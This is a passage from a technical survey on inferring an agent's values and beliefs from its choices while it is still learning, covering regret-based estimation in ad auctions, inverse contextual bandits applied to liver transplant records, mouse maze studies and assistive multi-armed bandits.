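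Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, estimate this value by assuming that the advertiser has low regret, however it learns. Regret here is the profit lost compared with the best single bid, made in every auction. The engine does not know how well the advertiser has learned, so it looks for every pair of a value v and a regret ε that is consistent with the bids. For each alternative bid, let ΔP be the change in clicks and ΔC the change in cost if the advertiser had made that bid throughout. A pair is consistent if, for every alternative,

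v ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks for $100 over 1,000 auctions. A higher bid would have brought 150 clicks for $200, and a lower one 60 clicks for $40. If the advertiser has no regret, the 50 extra clicks were worth at most the extra $100, so a click is worth at most $2.00. The 40 clicks it would have lost by bidding less were worth at least the $60 saved, so a click is worth at least $1.50. If we allow a regret of $10, the range widens to $1.25–$2.20.

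Now suppose the advertiser bid erratically and paid $150 for its 100 clicks. With no regret, a click would have to be worth at most $1.00 and at least $2.75, which is impossible. The two limits first meet at a regret of about $39, where the value is $1.78. An observer who wants a single estimate can use the value with the lowest regret.

The profits from all the possible bids depend on one unknown number, v, whereas the commuter's three rewards were unrelated, so even an advertiser who always makes the same bid gives the engine an upper and a lower limit on v. How much the engine learns also depends on the rivals' bids. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) makes the general point that watching an agent against a single fixed opponent reveals its preferences only for that interaction. If an advertiser's rivals never changed their bids, most alternative bids would have won the same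 position at the same price, and the engine would have learned nothing new from them.

Each alternative bid gives a linear inequality, so the consistent values for a given regret form a single interval. The engine estimates ΔP and ΔC from a sample of N auctions. Under weak assumptions about how smoothly ΔP and ΔC vary, the error in the set of consistent pairs shrinks at least as fast as (log N / N)^(1/3), so halving it takes somewhat more than eight times as much data. Standard methods assume the bidders have reached an equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing their bid. The error of these methods shrinks only slightly faster, as N^(−1/3).

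Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from nine advertiser accounts on Bing. They chose advertisers in one industry who changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used software. For each listing (an advertisement with its keywords), they estimated the value of a click as the one that gave the lowest regret as a proportion of profit. Almost 30 per cent of listings had a regret that was practically zero or negative. Regret can be negative because a bidder who changes bids at the right times can do better than any fixed bid. The other listings were spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 per cent, which suggests that those advertisers were still learning. On average, advertisers bid about 60 per cent of the estimated value of a click.

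Nekipelov and colleagues could not check these values, because only the advertisers knew the true ones. The regret figures are probably also too low, because the method picks the value that minimizes regret, and a bidder's true regret can only be equal or higher. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, a 2017 follow-up on auction data, suggests that the shape of the set of consistent pairs could help identify the learning algorithm as well as the value. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) instead assumes an algorithm and infers the values from it, so its method does not depend on the auction format.

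Assuming low regret to estimate a value is a problem when the observer also wants to test whether regret is low. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), regulators could use a similar calculation to check whether a seller's pricing algorithm is competitive. They would find the production cost at which the seller's prices show the least regret, and fail the seller if even that regret was too high. But in a simulation by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, sellers with uncompetitive prices could pass because their prices looked competitive for a seller with higher costs.

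*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a set of consistent rewards to problems with many states. The observer has several demonstrators, knows a limit on how far each one falls short of optimal, and keeps every reward function consistent with all these limits. A new demonstrator can never enlarge this set, and is certain to shrink it if they are close enough to optimal and spend enough time on actions that nobody has shown before. Suppose the existing demonstrators have covered 10 combinations of state and action, and the new one spends 30 per cent of their time on others. If the rewards of all combinations add up to 1, the set shrinks whenever the new demonstrator's shortfall is below 0.30/10, or 0.03. However, a flat reward always stays in the set.

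### Testing the method on bidders with known values

To test whether low regret is a good enough assumption for people, researchers need bidders whose true values they know. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) had 120 people play advertisers in groups of five. Each person received a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, and each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second. Participants could change their bids at any time and earned money in proportion to their final balance. Half the groups used GSP and half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which the best strategy is always to bid one's true value. The experimenters told participants their values in half the groups of each auction type, and the remaining participants had to work them out from their earnings.

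Participants never settled on a bid, and they changed their bids more often as the session went on, even in the VCG auction when they knew their values. But their regret from minute to minute fell. Over the second half of the session, they lost 10 to 20 per cent of the best profit available from a fixed bid, depending on the type of auction and what they had been told.

Nisan and Noti then estimated each person's value from the bids in the second half and compared the estimates with the true values. In the VCG auctions, the typical error was 23.37 per cent with the lowest-regret method and 23.38 per cent with the standard method of averaging each person's bids. In the GSP auctions, it was 25.51 per cent with the lowest-regret method, and 28.94 and 30.60 per cent with two methods that assume an equilibrium. Only the difference between the lowest-regret method and the worse of these two was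 statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The weaker assumption about learning therefore did not reduce accuracy, but none of the methods was very accurate.

The errors were largest for people with low values. Those with a value of 45 lost less than 6 per cent of the best possible profit, while those with a value of 21 lost more than half. The experimenters assigned the values at random, so differences between the people cannot explain this gap. Someone with a low value does best by accepting a poor position, but these participants kept overbidding to win better ones. The observer therefore overestimated what clicks were worth to them. More data of the same kind would not correct the error, because these bidders consistently behaved like people with higher values.

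### Using the whole regret curve

A later paper, *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017), improved the estimates by averaging over all possible values instead of picking the one with the lowest regret. Each value is weighted by exp(−λ × regret), so a larger λ gives less weight to values that imply high regret for the player. As λ grows without limit, the estimate approaches the lowest-regret value.

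They illustrate this with a game in which one player repeatedly chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. Down earns the first player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up earns an unknown x against Left and nothing against Right. In one session of an earlier experiment by Selten and Chmura, the first player chose Down 89 per cent of the time, and the second chose Left 68 per cent of the time.

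Among whole numbers, regret is lowest at x = 13, where the player loses 0.12 per round compared with always choosing Down. At x = 10 the regret is 0.33, but at x = 16 it is 1.47, because the player would have done much better by always choosing Up. A value a little below 13 is therefore more plausible than one equally far above it. With λ = 3, the weighted average is about 10.2, compared with a true value of 10.

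Nisan and Noti compared the methods on 108 sessions of such games and on the auction experiment. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error, in payoff units for the games and in coins for the auctions.

| | Equilibrium | Lowest regret | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games | 3.41 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| VCG auctions | 6.46 | 6.26 | 4.22 |
| GSP auctions | 9.73 and 9.87 | 8.02 | 5.09 |

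An observer who ignored the bids and guessed the middle value of 33 for everyone would have had a typical error of about 8.5 coins. The lowest-regret method barely improved on this in the GSP auctions, and both equilibrium methods did worse. The weighted average did much better, coming within 6 coins of the true value for 82 per cent of bidders in both kinds of auction.

Some of this improvement may come from the averaging itself, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the middle of the range that the observer considers possible. In the two-player games, however, the method still gave good results when Nisan and Noti made this range much wider. But the lowest-regret method was more accurate when they combined the evidence from both players in games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

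## How are changing beliefs inferred from real records of choices?

An advertiser who keeps overbidding may value clicks highly, or may wrongly believe that a better position will pay for itself. The bids look the same in both cases. To infer what the advertiser wants, an observer also has to infer what they believed each time they bid, and those beliefs change with experience.

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, try to infer both from a single record of choices. In their main example, clinicians choose one patient from a waiting list each time a donated liver becomes available, and the clinicians' idea of who should come first has changed over the decades. This is a contextual bandit, a bandit in which each option comes with a description that differs from one choice to the next. The observer sees the candidates' medical details and who received the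 liver, but not how good the clinicians thought the result was or what they believed beforehand.

### A hidden belief behind each choice

The model treats all the clinicians as one learner. The true value of giving a liver to a patient is a weighted sum of features such as age and blood test results, but the learner does not know the weights. Its belief is a normal distribution over them. For each liver, the learner does the following:

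1. Draw one set of weights at random from its belief.
2. Score the candidates with those weights and choose one by the Boltzmann formula.
3. Receive a reward equal to the chosen patient's true score plus random noise.
4. Update its belief by Bayes' theorem.

The learner is therefore using a form of Thompson sampling. Giles and Chan's observer had to know the learner's initial estimates, but this observer estimates the initial belief as well. It still has to assume how noisy the rewards are and how random the choices are.

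If the observer knew the rewards and the initial belief, it could calculate every later belief exactly. It knows neither, so it alternates between sampling possible histories and improving its estimates:

1. Guess the true weights and the initial belief.
2. Draw a reward for every past decision, using these guesses and the weights that the learner is currently supposed to have drawn.
3. Recalculate the belief at each decision from those rewards, then redraw the learner's weights for that decision, favouring weights that explain the choice.
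4. After many rounds of steps 2 and 3, adjust the guesses to make the sampled histories more probable, and return to step 2.

Suppose there is only one feature, the learner's initial belief about its weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in the rewards also has variance 1. The first patient scores 1 on the feature, so a reward of r moves the mean of the belief to r/2 and reduces its variance to 1/2. The observer currently guesses that the true weight is 0.4, and has drawn a weight of 1 for the learner's second decision. If the guess is right, the expected first reward is 0.4, whereas a reward of 2 would have moved the mean of the belief to 1. Under Bayes' theorem, 0.4 counts twice as much as 2, so the observer draws the unrecorded reward from a distribution centred on about 0.93, using the second choice as evidence about it.

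A second version of the method leaves out the rewards and the Bayesian updates. It assumes only that the belief drifts over time and that small changes are more likely than large ones. This version suits more kinds of learner, but it doesn't estimate the true weights.

### Tests with simulated clinicians

Hüyük and colleagues tested both versions with simulated demonstrators, who allocated 500 livers using the features of real patients. They set the true weights by fitting a regression to the survival times of real transplant patients. The table gives the observer's error in estimating the demonstrator's belief. This error is the sum of the absolute errors in eight weights, averaged over time and five runs.

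| Demonstrator | Standard Bayesian method | Bayesian updates | Drifting belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.241 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| Greedy | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
| Learns everything at once, halfway through | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Improves steadily | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Improves, then gets worse | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

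The version with Bayesian updates did best when the demonstrator was stationary or learned by Bayes' theorem, and the drifting version did best for the other three. However, the standard method's results varied widely between runs. Its standard error was 0.19 to 0.24 for the stationary, upper-confidence and greedy demonstrators, almost as large as the errors themselves. The stationary demonstrator fits the standard method's assumptions exactly, so a few badly fitted runs may account for much of the difference. The Bayesian version also had the correct value for how random the choices were, which an observer of real clinicians would not have.

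Dividing the record into periods and running the standard method on each made the estimates worse. With five equal periods, the errors rose to between 0.29 and 0.37 because each estimate used only a fifth of the data and ignored the neighbouring periods.

The Bayesian version also estimated the true weights more accurately than the standard method, except for the demonstrator who got worse, where the two were about equally accurate. T-REX, with the decisions ranked by date, had about three times the error of an observer that gave every feature the same weight. Ranking by date assumes that later decisions lead to better results, but later patients may be sicker and so have worse results even when clinicians choose well.

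### The record of liver transplants

Hüyük and colleagues then applied the drifting version to records from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network in the United States for 308,912 patients registered between 1995 and 2020. They removed patients who never had a transplant, cases involving minors, and incomplete records, which left 31,059 transplants. They sampled 2,500 of these and compared each recipient with two other patients who were waiting at the time. They measured a feature's importance as its share of the total absolute weight.

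In 2000, the least important features were creatinine, which indicates kidney function, and INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Both became much more important during the 2000s, then less important towards the end of the decade, and more important again from 2015. These changes fit a series of events that the method had no information about. In 2002, the transplant system introduced the MELD score, which ranks patients by the severity of their liver disease and gives most weight to INR and creatinine. Clinicians later made growing use of exceptions for conditions the score does not cover, such as liver cancer, until a cap on the exceptions came in 2015.

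Nobody recorded what the clinicians believed, so the agreement with known events is the only check on the result. Hüyük and colleagues say they could not hold back some of the choices to test predictions, because the estimated belief at each moment depends on the whole record. The agreement is also incomplete, since bilirubin, the third blood test in the MELD score, did not become more important until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that this is because the score gives bilirubin less weight and patients were sicker by then. That may be right, but it is easy to find an explanation once the result is known, which is why they warn users of the method to state their hypotheses in advance.

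A larger problem is that the drifting version does not separate what the clinicians wanted from what they believed. They may have learned that INR predicts which patients will die soon, or they may have followed the new rule without changing their minds. Either would increase the weight on INR. The Bayesian version is meant to separate the two, but Hüyük and colleagues tested it only in simulations. Using survival as the reward could have helped, but they did not want to assume how a patient's survival or death affects clinicians' beliefs. They say their results describe how decision-makers effectively behave, and they do not claim to have found the decision-makers' real intentions.

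### Learners that update in batches

Sampling thousands of possible histories is slow. *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) avoids it for learners that update their policy only after a batch of choices, as many recommender systems do. The observer replaces each unseen reward with its average value under the true weights. Each choice then gives a linear inequality in those weights, because the chosen option must have had the highest total of estimated reward and margin. The observer looks for the smallest weights that satisfy all the inequalities, which is a quadratic programming problem that standard software can solve quickly.

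Suppose an upper-confidence learner shows headline A 900 times and headline B 100 times in its first batch, and that the margin after n trials is 1/√n. If it shows only A in the second batch, A must be better by at least 1/√100 − 1/√900, or 0.067. A has now had 1,900 trials. If the learner switches to B for the third batch, A must be better by at most 1/√100 − 1/√1,900, or 0.077. The observer can therefore place the gap between 0.067 and 0.077 after three batches without sampling any rewards.

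The shortcut works because luck largely averages out over a batch of 1,000 choices, but it would fail for the canteen diner who gives up the better dish after one bad serving. IBCB would replace that serving with an average one and infer that the dish really was worse. Hüyük and colleagues' Bayesian version could represent the bad luck because it treats the reward and the belief as separate unknowns.

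Xu and colleagues tested IBCB on simulated learners that made 20 batches of 1,000 choices, with 10 options each time. They then started new learners on the estimated reward and on the true one, and counted how often the two made the same choice. With noiseless rewards and an upper-confidence learner, the choices matched 88 per cent of the time for IBCB, 83 per cent for standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and 81 per cent for Hüyük and colleagues' method. When the methods were given only the first half of the record, the figures were 84, 75 and 73 per cent. IBCB's advantage was therefore larger when a greater share of the data came from early in learning. IBCB took about 7 seconds to train on the full record, compared with 37 seconds for the standard method and 86 for Hüyük and colleagues'.

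The comparison is unfair to Hüyük and colleagues' method, which assumes an update after every choice, whereas IBCB assumes that the learner updates in batches, as it did here. Xu and colleagues also had to train Hüyük and colleagues' method on a sample of the data because the full record would have taken too long.

In a second test, Xu and colleagues used the MovieLens film ratings. IBCB again recovered the reward best, but it beat the standard method by only one percentage point when the learner used Thompson sampling. The standard method predicted that learner's final policy better, matching 87 per cent of its choices against 84 per cent for IBCB. Xu and colleagues suspect that IBCB did worse because it ignores the randomness of Thompson sampling. All the methods chose films with almost the same average reward, between 0.187 and 0.199. As in Guha and colleagues' test on the same dataset,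 the learner was the recommender, not a viewer.

### How mice learn a task

When researchers train an animal, they decide which responses earn a reward, so they can focus on how its behaviour changes. In *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020) divide each change in an animal's policy from one trial to the next into a learning component and random noise. This lets them compare different learning rules and different objectives the animal might be pursuing. One of their rules comes from REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely after it leads to reward. They recovered the correct settings from simulated choices before applying the method to two animal datasets.

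*Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) uses a neural network to infer the learning rule without assuming its form. In simulations, the network recovered the true rule. It also predicted more accurately than standard reinforcement learning rules how mice outside its training data would learn a sensory task. After several rewarded trials in a row, the mice changed their behaviour more in response to each result. An observer whose model gives every reward the same influence might conclude instead that the later rewards were worth more to the mouse.

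Mice may also be learning to maximise something other than the reward the experimenter has in mind. Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring single-animal learning objectives in mice decision-making*, try to infer the objective each mouse is learning to meet. This brings back the joint problem, because both the objective and the way the animal learns are unknown.

### A changing reward or a changing belief

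*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) allows the reward itself to change. It uses recordings of 20 mice that moved freely through a dark maze of 127 locations for seven hours. Ten mice were thirsty and could find water at one dead end. The other ten were not thirsty, and their maze had no water.

The model gives each location s a reward at time t of

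R(s, t) = w₁(t) u₁(s) + w₂(t) u₂(s) + …

Each u is a map that assigns a fixed reward to every location, and each w is a weight that drifts slowly over time. The mouse chooses by the Boltzmann formula. Ashwood and colleagues alternated between estimating the maps and estimating the weights, using 160 trips by thirsty mice. Two maps were enough, one with its reward at the water and one with its reward at the entrance, where the mice lived. Water had a higher reward than home at the start of a trip, but this reversed after about six seconds. For the other mice, the method found a home map and an "explore" map, which spread reward over much of the maze. The method predicted new trips far better than two methods that assumed a fixed reward.

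Ashwood and colleagues attribute the change to thirst and tiredness, but a change in belief could produce the same behaviour. Suppose the estimated reward at the water falls from 4 to 1. The mouse may want water only a quarter as much as before, or it may want water as much as ever but believe its chance of getting more has fallen from certain to one in four. Its expected reward is 1 in both cases, so its choice probabilities are the same everywhere in the maze. Beliefs could also explain the "explore" map, because a mouse that does not know what is in the maze has a reason to look around even if it gets no pleasure from exploring.

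The same ambiguity affects the liver transplant records. The drifting version of Hüyük and colleagues' method and Ashwood and colleagues' model both describe choices with weights that follow a random walk, but the weights are interpreted as beliefs in the first and as rewards in the second. Ashwood and colleagues suggest using their model on the transplant data to find the clinicians' goals. Doing so would probably reveal a pattern similar to the one that Hüyük and colleagues interpret as changing knowledge.

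Rewards are generally harder to infer when they can change, because more than one reward can explain the behaviour at each moment. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point and narrows the possibilities by preferring rewards that change as few times as possible. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models switches between a few distinct rewards instead of gradual change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) also accounts for what the animal did before. These assumptions make the estimates more stable, but a mouse's beliefs can switch as well as its rewards.

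Studies of the maze have mostly avoided the period when beliefs change fastest. Ashwood and colleagues selected similar trips using a method that left out roughly the first 25 from each mouse, which suited them because they were not studying learning. Jha, Geadah and Pillow (2024), in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped each thirsty mouse's first 20 minutes because it was still learning the maze. They fitted each mouse separately and found that three internal states, each with its own reward map, were usually enough. One state was a search for water, in which the mice typically spent less than half their time.

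### Observations that could separate them

An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by separately changing how thirsty the mouse is and what it knows about the water port. Giving a mouse water before it enters the maze should make the port less attractive without teaching the mouse whether the port works. If the port were secretly turned off instead, a thirsty mouse would still go there and would stop only after finding it empty. The two groups in the maze experiment do not provide this comparison, because they differed both in thirst and in whether there was any water to learn about.

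A record of when the port gave water would also help. The experimenter could then check whether visits decline with the total amount the mouse has drunk, which would suggest that it is less thirsty, or after unsuccessful visits, which would suggest that it is learning.

Brain measurements provide another kind of evidence. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the spontaneous behaviour of mice and compared them with levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in one part of the brain. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred reward accounted for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in dopamine. Dopamine also responds to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Its level therefore reflects both desire and belief, and researchers cannot separate the two without a record of outcomes.

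An observer studying people can ask them what they believe. For example, a clinician could estimate each candidate's chance of survival before choosing one. If the estimates changed in 2002 along with the choices, that would be evidence of learning. If only the choices changed, the clinician was probably following the new rule.

### How people explore

Laboratory bandit experiments come closer to this ideal because the researchers know every payoff. They can therefore calculate what a person should believe after each choice and study how the person uses that belief. According to *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, early research suggested that people choose options in proportion to their expected value, as in the Boltzmann model. Later studies found that people also consider how uncertain they are.

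Uncertainty can affect choices in two ways. In directed exploration, a person adds a bonus to the value of options they know little about. In random exploration, they choose less consistently when they are more uncertain. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* compares models of both kinds, following earlier work by the psychologist Samuel Gershman. Its upper-confidence model includes the bonus and keeps the amount of randomness fixed. In its Thompson sampling model, the randomness grows with the total uncertainty. A hybrid model combines the two.

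For two options, Thompson sampling with normal beliefs chooses the option that looks better with probability

P = Φ(V / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here V is the difference in estimated reward, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the person's uncertainties about the two options. If V is 5 points and the uncertainties are 3 and 4, the probability is 0.84. If both uncertainties double, the probability falls to 0.69. A Boltzmann model with a fixed β predicts the same probability in both cases, so an experimenter can tell the models apart by varying the uncertainties while holding V fixed.

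People seem to combine several exploration strategies. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* found that its participants used both demanding strategies and simple shortcuts, which its models represent as a bonus for new options and an occasional random choice. An observer that assumes only one strategy could mistake the effects of the others for preferences.

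### Reward scale, randomness and learning speed

In these experiments, researchers usually estimate the randomness of choice separately from the exploration bonus. *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps* gives each option a value of m + cv, where m is its expected reward, v is the uncertainty and c sets the size of the bonus. It then applies the Boltzmann formula with temperature τ = 1/β. The experimenter can estimate c and τ because m is in points and the experimenter knows how many points each option gave.

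In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward has no known unit, so the observer cannot separate its scale from the temperature τ. Ashwood and colleagues' maze model leaves out the temperature because the size of the reward weights already includes it. If all the weights fell by half during a trip, the mouse might care half as much about everything, or it might be choosing more carelessly. But carelessness alone could not explain why the weight on water fell while the weight on home rose.

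If a person is still learning, their choices may also change because their beliefs do. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 60 per cent of the time at first and 90 per cent of the time later. The logarithm of the odds rises from 0.41 to 2.20, a factor of about 5.4. The person may now care 5.4 times as much about the difference between the options, choose with a β that is 5.4 times as large, or believe that the difference is 5.4 times as large.

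Even when researchers know the payoffs, a short record makes it hard to separate the speed of learning from randomness in choice. For example, suppose two Q-learners in a bandit start with estimates of zero and move the chosen option's estimate part of the way towards the latest reward. The first moves it halfway and has β = 2. The second moves it a fifth of the way and has β = 5. After one reward of 1, both repeat their choice with probability 0.73. After a second reward, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.86, and distinguishing these reliably would take more than 300 repetitions of the experiment. The learners differ clearly only after many rewards, when the first repeats its choice 88 per cent of the time and the second over 99 per cent.

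Researchers check for such problems with parameter recovery. They simulate choices from a model with known parameters, fit the model to those choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. Ashwood and colleagues simulated 200 trips on a five-by-five grid and fitted their model to 80 per cent of them. After they corrected for differences that do not affect behaviour, such as a constant added to every reward, the estimated maps and weights closely matched the true ones. Jha and colleagues recovered two reward maps, and the probabilities of switching between them, from one simulated trajectory of 5,000 steps.

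Good recovery shows that the data can determine the parameters if the model is right, but not that the model is right. If Ashwood and colleagues had simulated a mouse with changing beliefs and a fixed liking for water, their method could have fitted its behaviour just as well and inferred a changing reward. A stronger test would simulate both kinds of mouse and check whether the observer can tell them apart. Hüyük and colleagues' tests partly meet this standard, since most of their simulated demonstrators did not learn in the way the observer assumed.

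### People who rate AI outputs

The same difficulty arises when developers use people's comparisons of an AI system's answers to estimate what people want. A rater may prefer long, confident answers on the first day and short, accurate ones a week later. The rater may have learned to spot errors, or may have adopted a different standard, perhaps after rereading the instructions.

Giving the rater an early pair of answers again would show whether their judgement had changed, but not why. To help find out why, the developers could mark the factual errors in some answers from the first day. If a new rater prefers the accurate answer when the errors are marked, but needs practice to prefer it without the marks, the practice has probably improved their knowledge. If the marks make no difference at first, the rater may not yet care much about accuracy, or may not trust the marks.

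## What changes when the observer can also act?

An observer that can act can give a learner the experience they are missing. In the canteen, a waiter could occasionally bring dish B to a diner who had given it up after one bad serving, giving the diner a chance to discover that B was better. But a waiter who always brought the diner's most frequent order could make the mistake permanent.

Chan and colleagues call this problem the assistive multi-armed bandit. A helper, meaning an observer that also acts, takes part in every choice:

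1. The person suggests an arm, based on earlier pulls and their rewards.
2. The helper sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the helper pulled and receives the reward. The helper never sees the reward.

The aim is to keep the pair's regret low. A helper that follows every suggestion does exactly as well as the person would alone. Doing better is harder because the helper can learn about the rewards only from the person's suggestions.

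### Copying the most frequent choice

Copying is a good way to help someone who already knows the best arm. Suppose the diner knows that B is worth 0.7 and A is worth 0.5, but makes Boltzmann errors and orders B only 73 per cent of the time. Alone, the diner loses about 5.4 per 100 meals. If the waiter always brings the most frequently ordered dish, the pair's total expected regret is at most

Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

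however long they continue. The sum runs over the worse arms, μ is an arm's average reward, f is the probability that the person suggests it, and the star marks the best arm. For the diner, the limit is about 1.8. It is finite because the chance that A leads the count falls exponentially with the number of meals. Someone who has to learn the rewards cannot match this, because for some rewards the regret of any bandit algorithm grows at least in proportion to log T.

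The bound requires independent suggestions, but a greedy learner's suggestions depend on one another. Suppose the diner does not know B's value and the first serving of B disappoints, which happens with probability 0.3. The diner then orders A, so each dish has one order. If the waiter breaks ties in favour of the latest order, A arrives. The diner learns nothing more about B and keeps ordering A, so A stays ahead in the count permanently. The pair then loses 0.2 at every meal, so the expected loss remains at least 0.06 per meal.

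Chan and colleagues outline a general proof with the same two steps. First, if the person and the helper both choose the arm with the known value in the same round, both keep choosing it in every later round. Second, this happens with positive probability.

The copying waiter does help some diners. If a diner gives up B after five servings, the waiter has seen five orders of B and one of A, and may bring B up to four more times before A catches up. Those servings could change the diner's mind. But 70 per cent of the diners who would abandon B without the waiter do so after a single serving, and the waiter cannot help them. Between 30 and 43 per cent of diners therefore still end up with the worse dish.

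### Exploring on the person's behalf

A helper that explores can prevent this. Chan and colleagues prove that some helper can bring the pair's regret per round down to zero if the person suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other. Their helper pulls every arm on a schedule that becomes sparser but never ends, and in all other rounds it pulls the most frequently suggested arm.

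For example, the waiter could bring B at meals 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, whatever the diner orders. This takes up only 100 of the first 10,000 meals. After one disappointing serving, the diner needs on average 2.5 more servings to bring B's average back to 0.5, and then orders B again. As the servings add up, the average approaches 0.7, B takes the lead in the count, and the waiter brings it at nearly every meal.

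This helper doesn't need to infer any values, or to know anything about how the person learns beyond the one condition. However, the result guarantees only that the regret per round eventually vanishes, which could take a long time.

### A poor strategy that is easy to help

A person who learns badly alone can be an ideal partner for an observer who can also act. Suppose that A now also pleases or disappoints with equal probability, and that the diner follows win-stay-lose-shift. The diner switches away from B after 30 per cent of servings and from A after 50 per cent, so in the long run orders B 62.5 per cent of the time. That gives 7.5 fewer pleasing meals per 100 than always ordering B, and the shortfall never shrinks.

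A waiter who knows the rule can work out the result of every meal before choosing the next dish. After the waiter brings B, the diner's next order is B only if they liked that serving, so an order for A means they didn't. The waiter can therefore apply any bandit algorithm to the record of dishes and outcomes, including the optimal one. Chan and colleagues conclude that the pair can achieve the lowest regret possible in an ordinary bandit, where the player sees the rewards.

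This depends on the diner reacting to the dish that arrived, which may not be the one they ordered, and on the waiter being able to treat the order as a report instead of a request. A diner who ordered B after every good serving of either dish, and A after every bad one, would be just as easy to help, even though they wouldn't be trying to get a good meal. A greedy diner reveals much less, because if B has pleased them in eight of its first ten servings, they will order it again whatever the eleventh is like.

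Chan and colleagues also prove that no helper can do well unless the suggestions carry enough information. Suppose each of N arms is equally likely to be the best, and the helper pulls a wrong arm in a given round with probability at most f. Then

I ≥ (1 − f) log₂ N − 1

where I is the mutual information, in bits, between the best arm and all the suggestions so far. With 1,024 arms and f = 0.1, the suggestions must provide at least 8 of the 10 bits that identify the best arm. With four arms they must provide 0.8 of 2 bits, and with two arms the bound is below zero and rules nothing out. The same minimum applies to the information that the suggestions carry about what the person has experienced. A helper that always pulls the arm it currently believes to be best therefore cannot achieve the lowest rate of regret, because the person never learns enough about the others.

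### Helping simulated learners

Chan and colleagues tested these results on the same four-armed bandits as in their inference experiment, but over 50 rounds. Someone who knew the best arm would collect a total reward of about 40 on average. The researchers trained one neural network to help each of the five kinds of learner, and another to help a near-optimal person. They used the simulated rewards in training, but the networks' only inputs were the suggestions and the pulls. The table shows how much the networks' help changed the total reward. The regret figures are averages over 100,000 runs.

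| Learner | Helper trained for this learner | Helper trained for a near-optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the right helper, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, roughly half its regret alone and close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner, which used the Gittins index. In theory the two regrets should be equal, and Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect training. They give the same reason for why the Gittins index learner did worse with a helper than alone, since a helper that followed every suggestion would have left its regret unchanged.

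The helper that assumed a near-optimal person was worse than no help for every learner except the one using the upper credible limit algorithm. A helper trained for the wrong kind of learner could also do harm.

Chan and colleagues then measured how much each learner's first five suggestions revealed about the best arm. The learners included versions of epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling with less randomness. The correlation between this information and the pair's regret was −0.82, so the information accounts for about two thirds of the variation in regret. Less random learners were generally easier to help. But the comparison included only about a dozen learners, and most were versions of the same two rules.

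### Exploring, observing and exploiting

In another version of the task, the helper moves first in each round and either pulls an arm or lets the person choose. It can learn about the person only by letting them choose, which uses up a round. The trained helper began by pulling all the arms about equally often, so that the person could estimate each arm's reward. It then let the person choose for a while, and pulled the arm it judged best for the remaining rounds. A helper trained for a near-optimal person skipped the first stage, because such a person has nothing to learn.

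In the first stage, the helper chooses what the person practises. When diners practised alone, nearly three in seven gave up B. If the waiter instead serves B ten times, whatever the diner orders, about 5 per cent of diners will have an average below 0.5 at the end. With 30 servings, the figure is under 1 per cent.

Win-stay-lose-shift was less useful in this version. The helper has to accept whatever the person chooses, so a choice that only shows whether the previous one won can waste a round.

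### From simulated to real people

Chan and colleagues used only programs as learners. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) paired real people with several programs and found that a team could do better than either the person or the program alone.

Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) returned to simulation in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* to study a learner who also misjudges risk, giving losses more weight than gains and overestimating small probabilities. The helper knows the exact size of these biases. It sees a label for each outcome, such as which meal arrived, but not the outcome's value to the person. It finds values for the labels that would explain the person's choices, removes the effect of the biases, and picks the arm with the highest corrected average.

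The evidence for this method is weak. In a bandit where the riskier arm was better, help raised the average total over 300 rounds from 82.0 to 84.1, an improvement that was not statistically significant. An unbiased learner averaged 100.4. In a bandit where the safer arm was better, help lowered the total from 161.4 to 159.2, a statistically significant drop, because it removed some of the caution that suited that bandit.

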